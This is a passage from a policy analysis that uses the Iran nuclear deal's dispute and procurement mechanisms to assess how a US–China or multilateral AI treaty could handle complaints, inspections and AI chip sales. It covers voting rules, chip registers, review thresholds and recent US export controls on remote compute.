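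The American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting included the understanding. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called more generally for AI to stay under human control. Nobody signed the Iran deal either, but its text was long and public, and each side could quote it against the other. An American or Chinese official who wanted to complain about military AI would first have to establish what the other government had promised.

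Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what these would contain or give a timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the Chinese side had announced an action plan for the whole relationship, but this also lacked details. The presidents were expected to meet again in Miami in December and may fill some of these gaps then.

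### What AI treaty proposals say about complaints

Researchers have developed proposals for AI agreements in much more detail than governments have, although few have written full treaty texts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, both of which are open to all states.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. They want all countries to join eventually, but at first an Executive Council of only the United States and China would run the agreement.

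The draft limits training runs, in which developers use large amounts of data and computation to set a model's parameters. It measures this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. The upper limit is low, at about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

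Any member could complain about any other. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, after which the complainant could go to the Executive Council. The Council could demand extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

However, the Council can act only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block any finding against itself. Other countries would have no vote and so could not block findings against themselves. Inspections of suspected sites would also need consensus, so the United States and China could block inspections of their own sites, while other countries could not. Once the Council agreed to an inspection, the government would have to open the site within 24 hours, much faster than the Iran deal's 24 days.

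Scher and colleagues therefore rely on members to enforce the agreement themselves. A member with credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, normally after trying sanctions and other measures. The Council would review these actions afterwards, again by consensus, so the United States could veto a finding that it had bombed a data centre without good reason.

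The draft's dispute procedure is based on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft's commentary on Protective Actions cites the UN's earlier sanctions on Iran as a precedent and mentions that most of them were lifted because of the 2015 deal. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) looks for lessons for AI in five sets of security arrangements. It discusses the Iran deal briefly under the IAEA, but the Joint Commission is not one of its cases. None of these works uses the commission as a model, so the commission's usefulness for AI has to be inferred from its rules and record.

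The closest parallel in Wasil and colleagues is the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. Each side sent diplomats, officers and technical experts to a joint commission that met in confidence and decided by consensus. The commission helped resolve disputes under the original treaty, but its successor under New START did not meet after October 2021. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Both countries said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but neither could check this by inspection.

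A commission of two governments can work for years if both want it to, but either can end it by refusing to attend. When the United States left the Iran deal's commission in 2018, the seven remaining members could still meet.

### How an AI deal would differ from the Iran deal

Because only Iran accepted nuclear limits, the other participants could be strict about centrifuges without restricting their own. In an AI agreement among leading developers, every member would be limited and could be accused of breaking the limits. Each government would have a reason to be fair, since it may need fair treatment itself, but all of them would also share an interest in loose rules.

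The IAEA monitored Natanz, so the Iran deal's commission did not have to find out for itself what was happening there. No comparable agency inspects AI data centres. Scher and colleagues propose a technical body to do this, and would also let the United States and China each run its own verification. Without such a body, the members would have to argue about the facts as well as the rules, and the accused state would have a vote on both.

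Snapback also relied on earlier UN sanctions that could be restored. The UN has no past sanctions on American or Chinese AI to restore, and either country could veto new ones.

### Consensus

The Iran deal's consensus rule worked best when Iran needed permission for an activity, because the activity stayed prohibited unless the commission agreed. Scher and colleagues apply the same default to medium-sized training runs, each of which American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve in writing.

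In an agreement with only two members, each government would judge its rival's projects. If the United States refused a Chinese training run on weak grounds, China could refuse an American one in return. The threat of retaliation might discourage unfair refusals, but it might also lead the two governments to approve each other's doubtful runs, especially if their companies were pressing for permission and the decisions were secret.

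A third member with no large AI companies would have less reason to join such a bargain and could object. Having five members would make leniency less likely but increase the risk of deadlock, since any one of them could refuse a harmless medical model for unrelated political reasons. The members could reduce this risk by approving routine categories in advance.

Consensus is a worse rule for updating the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then achieve what had previously taken nine times as much computation. A fixed limit would therefore weaken over time, and any member that benefited could block a stricter one. Wasil and colleagues describe a similar problem in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls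 by consensus, where Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the control lists.

The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body tighten a limit immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so either government could restore the old limit by withholding approval. An agreement could instead let the change stand unless the Council voted to cancel it, much as the Security Council treated sales to Iran. But if there were only two members, the official could then impose a new limit on both with the support of only one. Neither country is likely to accept this except for small or temporary changes.

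### A majority vote on access

The Iran deal let five of eight participants overrule Iran on access to a suspected site. The table applies a simple-majority rule to smaller groups, in which the accuser votes for an inspection and the accused votes against it.

| Members | Votes needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | The accused can always block access |
| 3 | 2 | The remaining member |
| 5 | 3 | Any two of the remaining three |

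With two members, the accuser cannot win a majority if the accused votes against it. Taking away the accused's vote would not help, because the accuser would then decide alone. The accuser needs one supporter in a group of three and two in a group of five, whether or not the accused can vote.

A third member would have great power, and both sides would try to influence it. They would also struggle to agree on one, since China would probably object to the United Kingdom, and the United States to Russia. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, but analysts quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) called their joint declaration vague. If the third member later left, the agreement would again have two members and no usable majority.

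Five members would be more stable, since three votes would still be a majority if one member left. But the choice of members could decide most votes in advance. If the five were the permanent members of the Security Council, the United States, the United Kingdom and France could order inspections in China whenever they agreed. China and Russia would need a vote from one of those three to order an inspection in the United States. Iran accepted a similar imbalance in 2015, when it was seeking relief from severe sanctions, but China has no comparable reason to accept one.

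In an agreement with only two members, a fixed number of inspections that neither can veto would work better than a vote. The first START treaty allowed short-notice inspections of suspect activities. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 20 inspections a year in any country, with Council approval required. A two-member agreement could keep the cap and drop the approval requirement, so that each government could demand up to 20 inspections a year without the other's agreement.

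The draft also requires the inspected country to approve the inspectors. The two governments would have to agree on a list of inspectors in advance, or the accused country could delay a visit by rejecting the team.

### Confidentiality

The members would have good reasons to keep some information secret. Inspectors might learn the locations of military computers, the contents of private training data or a company's methods. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States once rejected a method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect proprietary information. They expect governments to accept more openness about AI only in proportion to the danger those governments see.

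The Joint Commission mistakenly applied the same secrecy to its interpretations of the deal. An AI commission would also have to interpret its agreement. For example, if a developer trained a model with slightly less than the permitted computation, then carried out ten smaller training runs to improve it, the members would have to decide whether to add the runs together. They could publish their answer without revealing anything about a particular model. If they kept it secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether the limit still constrained developers.

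Secret interpretations would be most dangerous in an agreement between two states, because both might benefit from a loose interpretation and nobody else would know about it. With three or five members, more governments would know, but under the Iran deal's rule any one of them could still block publication. A better rule would be to publish every interpretation within a few days unless all members agree to withhold it.

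The MIRI draft would instead let the head of the technical body publish detailed information if he or she thought this might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. This power would keep members from hiding the gravest problems, but it would not clearly cover an ordinary decision about how to count training runs.

### A neutral coordinator

The EU coordinated the Joint Commission while also being one of its members. This caused trouble after 2018, when the EU had to relay Iran's complaints about European conduct. An AI agreement could avoid this conflict of interest by appointing a coordinator who isn't a party to it.

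An agreement between two states would need an outside coordinator, because either member would be a party to every dispute. A group of three could give the job to whichever member was not involved in the dispute, but that member would also cast the deciding vote on access. Five members could rotate the role and replace the coordinator whenever its own government was the accuser or the accused, though an outsider would probably still be simpler.

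Scher and colleagues give their technical body a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years and may reappoint once. Because the Council acts by consensus, neither the United States nor China could dismiss the Director-General alone. But either could leave the post empty by refusing every candidate, much as the restored UN sanctions committee on Iran went without a chair. The agreement should let the incumbent stay until a successor takes over and name a deputy to act if the post is vacant.

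The coordinator would need few powers. The most useful would be to record when each complaint arrived, confirm that it met the formal requirements and publish the date, which the Iran deal did not require.

### Timed complaints

The Iran deal's deadlines are its easiest rules to transfer to a small group. They work as well with two members as with five, because a complaint moves forward when the time runs out, whether or not a majority agrees. An accused government could refuse to attend meetings, but it could not extend the deadline without the complainant's agreement.

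The deadlines would have to be much shorter. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to complete a run of 10²² FLOP. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, 1,600 of them would reach the draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ in a week, and 16,000 would reach it in less than a day. The Iran deal's 35-day procedure would be far too slow to stop either run.

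Even five days for an explanation may be too long. A better rule would require the accused state to pause the disputed activity as soon as it received a complaint, at least until inspectors had visited. The Iran deal had no such rule, and Iran went on enriching uranium for more than five years after the E3 complained. The MIRI draft requires governments to halt an illegal run once they discover it, but a government could avoid this duty by denying that the run exists.

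A compulsory pause would be open to abuse, since a government could use a false complaint to delay a rival's legitimate project. The members could limit each pause to one building and a few days, and limit how many pauses each government could demand in a year.

### Snapback without UN sanctions

Snapback let a single complainant restore a penalty unless a vote stopped it. An AI agreement could easily copy this voting rule, but its members would struggle to find a penalty that would hurt the offender more than the complainant.

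The most obvious remedy is for the complainant to stop observing the limits too. This requires no preparation, and Iran used it against the United States. But if the limits exist because large training runs are dangerous, a second government conducting them makes everyone less safe, including, in a group of three or five, the members that had done nothing wrong.

Trade measures would be less dangerous, and stronger in a larger group, because four economies can impose more pressure than one. But in a group of five, each of the five governments could start the process. The failed American attempt to restore UN sanctions on Iran in 2020 shows that the text would have to define who counts as a member and state that a government loses its right to complain when it leaves.

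Scher and colleagues mention several technical possibilities that they left out of their draft. Governments could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently shut down the chips, or build new chips that stopped working unless several governments kept renewing a licence. The licence comes closest to snapback, because one government could impose the penalty without a vote by withholding its approval.

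Giving a rival this power would also be dangerous. China could disable American hospitals' AI systems along with an illegal training run, unless the licences distinguished between uses. Both governments would have to trust that the locks contained no hidden means of spying or sabotage. Engineers have not yet shown that they can build such a system reliably, so an agreement could not depend on it soon.

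Force is a poor substitute. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for their Protective Actions. Iran has kept inspectors out of the damaged sites since then. A strike on a Chinese or American data centre could cause the same loss of information and would carry a far greater risk of war.

### An invented training run

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and an engineer tells American officials about an undeclared building near Chongqing. She says 1,600 chips inside have been training a new model for two days. At the speed estimated above, the run will pass the limit in another five days.

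Under the 2026 arrangements, the United States could report an incident to China through the incident channel. China could deny the report, and neither state would have to do anything more.

Under the Iran deal's access rule, China would have up to 14 days to reach an arrangement with the inspectors before the members considered the matter. Uranium can leave traces that survive a clean-up, but an AI model is a file, and engineers could send a copy elsewhere over a network and erase the original within hours. China would therefore gain much more from a delay than Iran did.

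Under the MIRI draft, China would have to explain itself within five days, just as the run reached the limit. The United States could ask for an inspection immediately, but China could veto it in the Council. If a third country had a vote, that country would decide the outcome. If the members were the five permanent members of the Security Council, the United States would need both the United Kingdom and France to support it, unless Russia voted against China.

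If the agreement allowed a set number of inspections that nobody could veto, the United States could inspect the building without anyone's support. China would have to pause the run and open the building within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues propose letting officials watch the site during that time and search vehicles leaving it, so it would be hard to remove 1,600 chips. Data could still leave over a network cable, so inspectors would also need the building's records of power use and data traffic. China might have altered the records, but the chips alone would prove that it had an undeclared site.

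If China refused to open the building, it would break a clear rule on a known date, and the United States would not have to prove what was inside. That would be a simpler complaint than one about an unseen training run.

If the inspectors confirmed the run, the two governments would still have to agree on a penalty, so China could block any that the Council proposed. The agreement could borrow the reversed vote from snapback. Inspectors would seal the chips, and the seals would stay on unless both governments agreed to remove them. China could still break the seals, but if inspectors remained at the site, the United States would quickly find out and could then decide whether to keep observing the limit itself.

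## A procurement channel for AI chips and computing power

By the time inspectors find 1,600 undeclared chips near Chongqing, the chips have already been made, sold and delivered. States in an AI agreement could intervene earlier by reviewing sales, as the Iran deal's procurement channel did for carbon fibre and machine tools. But the trade in AI chips is far larger than Iran's trade in dual-use items, and a company can use a chip in another country without importing it.

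### What the members would review

Advanced chips fit the channel best. Like carbon fibre, they have both ordinary and dangerous uses, and governments can list them by performance. The US control list already has entries for the most powerful chips and for servers that contain them. An AI agreement would also need a rule covering foreign subsidiaries, because a Chinese company could otherwise place its order through one in Singapore. American guidance of May 2026 confirmed that the US licence requirement follows such subsidiaries wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

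Chip-making equipment is more like the parts for a centrifuge, because a country with it can produce the restricted item itself. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes how the United States added eight entries to its control list in December 2024 and revised eight more, covering chip-making machines, related software and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The members should review this equipment most strictly, since one undetected sale could lead to many undeclared chips.

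Renting computing power does not move goods across a border. A Chinese company can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but apparently could rent them, and several Southeast Asian countries became leading importers. For years the US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

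An AI agreement could borrow wording from Annex IV of the Iran deal, which extends the procurement channel to services related to the "use" of listed goods. The negotiators were probably thinking of training and maintenance, but renting out a chip is also a service related to its use. An AI agreement should name rented computing explicitly, to avoid years of argument over whether "use" covers it.

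Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are the hardest to review. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without training it. In January 2025 the Biden administration required licences to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the Trump administration removed that control in November 2026. The members could require approval for an open sale of weights, but customs officers cannot stop a copy sent over a network, and security rules for the developers would probably do more to prevent such copying.

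### A register of chips

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, calls the procurement channel the Iran deal's "one novel monitoring mechanism". In his view, the deal's other unusual measures mostly applied standard monitoring more often or at more types of facility. He writes that Iran had to report its purchases and get them approved, but Resolution 2231 put that duty on the exporting state. If an AI agreement required only chip sellers to report, a buyer could avoid review by finding a seller who ignores the rules. Requiring buyers to report as well would allow the two sets of reports to be compared.

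To illustrate how governments could track AI chips, Baker imagines a treaty with three duties. Unlike the procurement channel, it would not involve approving sales. Governments would make sure that every cutting-edge AI chip had a unique identifier and other required features. They would report each chip's location, specifications and identifier to an international organisation, and would also report the machines that make such chips. They would allow chips suited to data centres only in factories, data centres, and storage or destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. Baker stresses that this is a demonstration of what is feasible, not a policy proposal.

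The register would start at the factory. Instruments on the machines could count the chips produced, monitors at the gates could check what left, and inspectors could compare the factory's purchases of materials with its declared output. Baker also suggests using satellite images and inspections of suspected sites to find secret factories and data centres.

If the members of an AI agreement had a reliable count of the chips that factories had made, they could subtract the chips they had located to find how many were missing. The Iran channel had no such total to compare its proposals with.

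Some governments have begun to collect some of the data for such a register. Under an American rule of November 2026, suppliers that send chips without a licence to US-owned companies in five countries must report every month. The reports give the parties and their parent companies, the destination, and the product, its computing performance, quantity and date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The listed details do not include serial numbers, so the reports would help officials count chips but not trace a particular one. Malaysia's trade minister said the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two sets of figures could reveal shipments that never reached their declared destination.

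Location checks over a network could add to this. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. That can tell Kuala Lumpur from Beijing, but not one building from the next. It also doesn't show who is using the chip remotely.

### How many sales the members would have to review

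The Iran channel received 37 proposals in about 30 months, or roughly 15 a year. A chip channel would receive far more, though the number depends on the smallest shipment the members decide to review.

Voronoi's *Ranked* estimates that Nvidia shipped computing capacity equal to 2.96 million of its H100 chips in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5 percent of the total for the companies it covers. Together, those companies therefore shipped about 4.5 million H100 equivalents, and at that rate they would ship 18 million in a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's entire cumulative capacity at just over 15 million H100 equivalents, in data that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to January 2026.

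One possible threshold is the November 2026 rule's 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), an American measure of a chip's maximum computing power. This is about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch figures quoted by The Vanguard USA. If members reviewed only shipments of at least that size, 18 million H100 equivalents would require at most 24,000 reviews.

The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds. The third column assumes that only half of the chips cross a border, a rough guess based on Epoch AI's finding that about half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips in 2023–2025 came from five large American companies. The last column uses Scher and colleagues' estimate of computing speed to show how long the chips in one shipment of that size would take to reach their proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

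| Smallest shipment reviewed (H100 equivalents) | Most reviews a year, all sales | Most reviews a year, half of sales | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 24,000 | 12,000 | 15 days |
| 1,680 | 10,700 | 5,400 | 7 days |
| 10,000 | 1,800 | 900 | 27 hours |
| 100,000 | 180 | 90 | Under 3 hours |

The real numbers would be lower. If the members set the threshold at 750 but the average reviewed shipment was ten times that size, they would review at most 1,200 cross-border sales a year. The Iran deal's working group met about 17 times a year and usually had less than one new proposal per meeting. On the same schedule, a chip channel would have at most about 70 proposals per meeting.

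The workload would also grow quickly. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter to late October 2026, 110 percent more than a year earlier. If the computing capacity sold grew at the same rate, every review count in the table would more than double within a year.

A buyer could try to avoid review by splitting a large order into small ones. The Biden administration's 2025 rule dealt with this by counting each recipient's total for the year. It exempted up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient a year, about 1,680 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). An AI agreement should count the total for each parent company, since otherwise a buyer could get around the limit by creating new subsidiaries.

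The members would have to ignore cross-border shipments below 600,000 H100 equivalents to bring the workload down to Iran's 15 proposals a year. That would defeat the purpose, because 100,000 H100 equivalents could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under three hours. A threshold of 10,000 would be more reasonable if the agreement limited training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP, because that many chips would need about 16 weeks to reach it. With a lower limit, no threshold would both keep the number of reviews manageable and catch every dangerous shipment.

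The members could avoid this problem by requiring approval only for chip-making equipment and for sales that raise a specific concern. All other chip sales would go into the register without a vote. The Iran deal did something similar for light-water reactors, whose suppliers only had to notify the Security Council.

### When the reviewers are competitors

The seven states in the Iran deal's procurement channel reviewed sales to only one country. In an AI agreement, the members would review each other's sales, often to customers they were competing for. Huawei supplied 132,000 of the H100 equivalents that Voronoi counted, about 3 percent of the total. If every member had to approve each sale, China could block Nvidia's sale to a Brazilian data centre and leave the customer to Huawei. The United States could block Huawei's sales in the same way.

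The Iran deal's rules would not prevent this, because an objecting state did not have to show that a sale was dangerous. The details required in each proposal would also give every government a list of its rivals' customers.

Cross-border review would also fall unevenly. An American company buying Nvidia chips for a data centre in Texas would need no approval because it exports nothing, while a Chinese company buying the same chips would need approval. The exempt purchases could be very large. Hyperscale customers, the largest data-centre operators, accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October 2026 quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). China is unlikely to accept such one-sided review in an agreement that limits both countries.

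Requiring approval for domestic sales too would treat both countries equally, but it would let China veto data centres in Texas, which the United States would never agree to. A register can cover domestic deliveries without giving anyone a veto, which is another reason to prefer it.

Members could still object to sales on a few factual grounds, such as an undeclared delivery site, a buyer that had exceeded its yearly allowance, or missing chips from an earlier order. A technical body could check whether an objection was true. A government could not validly object just because it wanted its own company to win the contract.

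### The American alternative

The main alternative to a channel is for each country to license its own exports. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, extended US licensing to rented computing.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is based there. Linked data centres count as one, and the duty continues after the sale. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, whoever holds the chips needs a licence, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Data centres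 that already served such customers have 90 days to get one.

The rule also requires a licence when someone uses the rented chips to train or supply models for the restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). It exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there, though US-owned companies are exempt if the supplier files the monthly reports.

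The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats missing information more strictly than the Iran channel, where a state's silence counted as consent. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An AI agreement should use the same presumption for large sales, because it gives buyers a reason to provide the information.

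National licensing has other advantages. No rival can veto a decision, companies don't have to reveal their customers to a foreign government, and officials can change the rules quickly when the technology changes.

Those quick changes are a drawback for buyers. The Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce it. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing case by case, instead of presuming refusal, sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. In November it restricted rentals of such chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* reports that the agency also takes the position that renting them to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier advice on computing services.

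The licensing government can also have a financial interest in the sale. President Trump announced that the United States would take a 25 percent fee on H200 sales to China, according to JD Supra (2026). The fee gives Washington a reason to approve doubtful sales. Competition would bias a rival government the other way, toward refusing even harmless sales.

American licensing also does not limit American companies at home, so China would not treat it as a substitute for an agreement. The most workable arrangement would probably combine the two systems. Each government would license its own exports, but the agreement would require governments to register large sales and refuse any to undeclared sites.

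### What inspectors could learn in a data centre

The simplest end-use check for chips is to confirm that they are where the buyer said they would be. Under a method Baker takes from earlier work by Yonadav Shavit, inspectors pick chip identifiers at random from the register and ask the operator to show them those chips.

A small sample would usually be enough to detect a large theft. Suppose a buyer has secretly moved 500 of its 10,000 chips. If inspectors check 60 at random, they have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one missing. If only 100 chips were missing, they would need to check about 300 for the same chance. An operator might claim that the chosen chips had just left for another site, so Baker suggests requiring each site to hold a chip for a minimum time before shipping it on.

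Inspectors could also look for undeclared chips, compare power use with the number of machines, and check whether cables link the site to other data centres. A foreign government would have to let outsiders near sensitive equipment, as Russia and the United States did under New START. Their inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid the warheads' design. Inspectors could similarly count servers without seeing what was on them.

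Establishing what the chips had been used for would be much harder. Carbon fibre stays in the fuel tank made from it, but a chip leaves no such product behind. It can run a hospital's software in the morning and train a prohibited model at night, and it will look the same the next day. Baker points out that nuclear inspections offer no obvious model for checking how someone uses software or computing hardware.

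He suggests that chips could keep a record of their activity that would show any tampering, but this still needs research and development. Until it works, inspectors would depend on the operator's own records. Those could show that a customer rented 5,000 chips for three weeks, which is useful evidence of a large training run. They would not show what the customer trained.

The owner of the chips may not know either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. The customer may also be acting for someone else. The January 2026 American rule therefore requires Chinese importers to vet their own customers and prevent remote use by banned parties, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains. But the importers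 earn money from the customers they vet.

A technical body that belonged to no single member should carry out these checks. China would suspect American inspectors of spying for Nvidia or the US military, and American officials might overlook problems at a valuable customer.

### Why a buyer would use the channel

A buyer will accept identifiers, inspections and delays only if approved trade is worth more than smuggling, secret rentals or locally made chips. If members approved a sale and then punished the companies involved, as the United States threatened to do to Iran's suppliers after 2018, buyers would have little reason to use the channel.

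Lawful trade with China was once substantial. The chips Nvidia made for the Chinese market accounted for around 15 percent of its sales while their export was legal, according to Epoch AI. In the financial year ending in January 2025, that would have been about $15 billion. In November 2026, Nvidia assumed no computing revenue from Chinese data centres in its forecast for the next quarter, as Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports, even though BIS was still willing to consider some licences. The forecast alone does not show whether American conditions or Chinese policy explains the lack of expected revenue.

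The American conditions are unattractive to Chinese buyers. Besides the fee and the customer checks, the chips must undergo independent testing in the United States, and the exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A buyer therefore pays more, waits behind American customers and could lose access when Washington changes its policy.

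An agreement could offer better terms in return for stricter checks. Members could promise a decision by a fixed date, remove the fee, and allow a set amount of computing each year that no government could withdraw without proof of a violation. Buyers in third countries would benefit too. A Malaysian-owned data centre now needs a licence for chips that a nearby American-owned competitor can import without one. Members could use a shared register to treat both the same way.

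Access to new chips would also give buyers a lasting reason to comply. Nvidia launched the H100 in late 2022, and by January 2026 the chip brought in less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder. A buyer caught diverting chips could keep the ones it had, but it would fall further behind with each new generation it could not buy.

The channel only works if the approved chips are good enough. BIS says its controls reflect the need to keep the United States technologically superior, so Washington may offer China only older models. China would then have good reason to keep developing Huawei's chips and to look for ways around the channel, even if the members approved its orders quickly.
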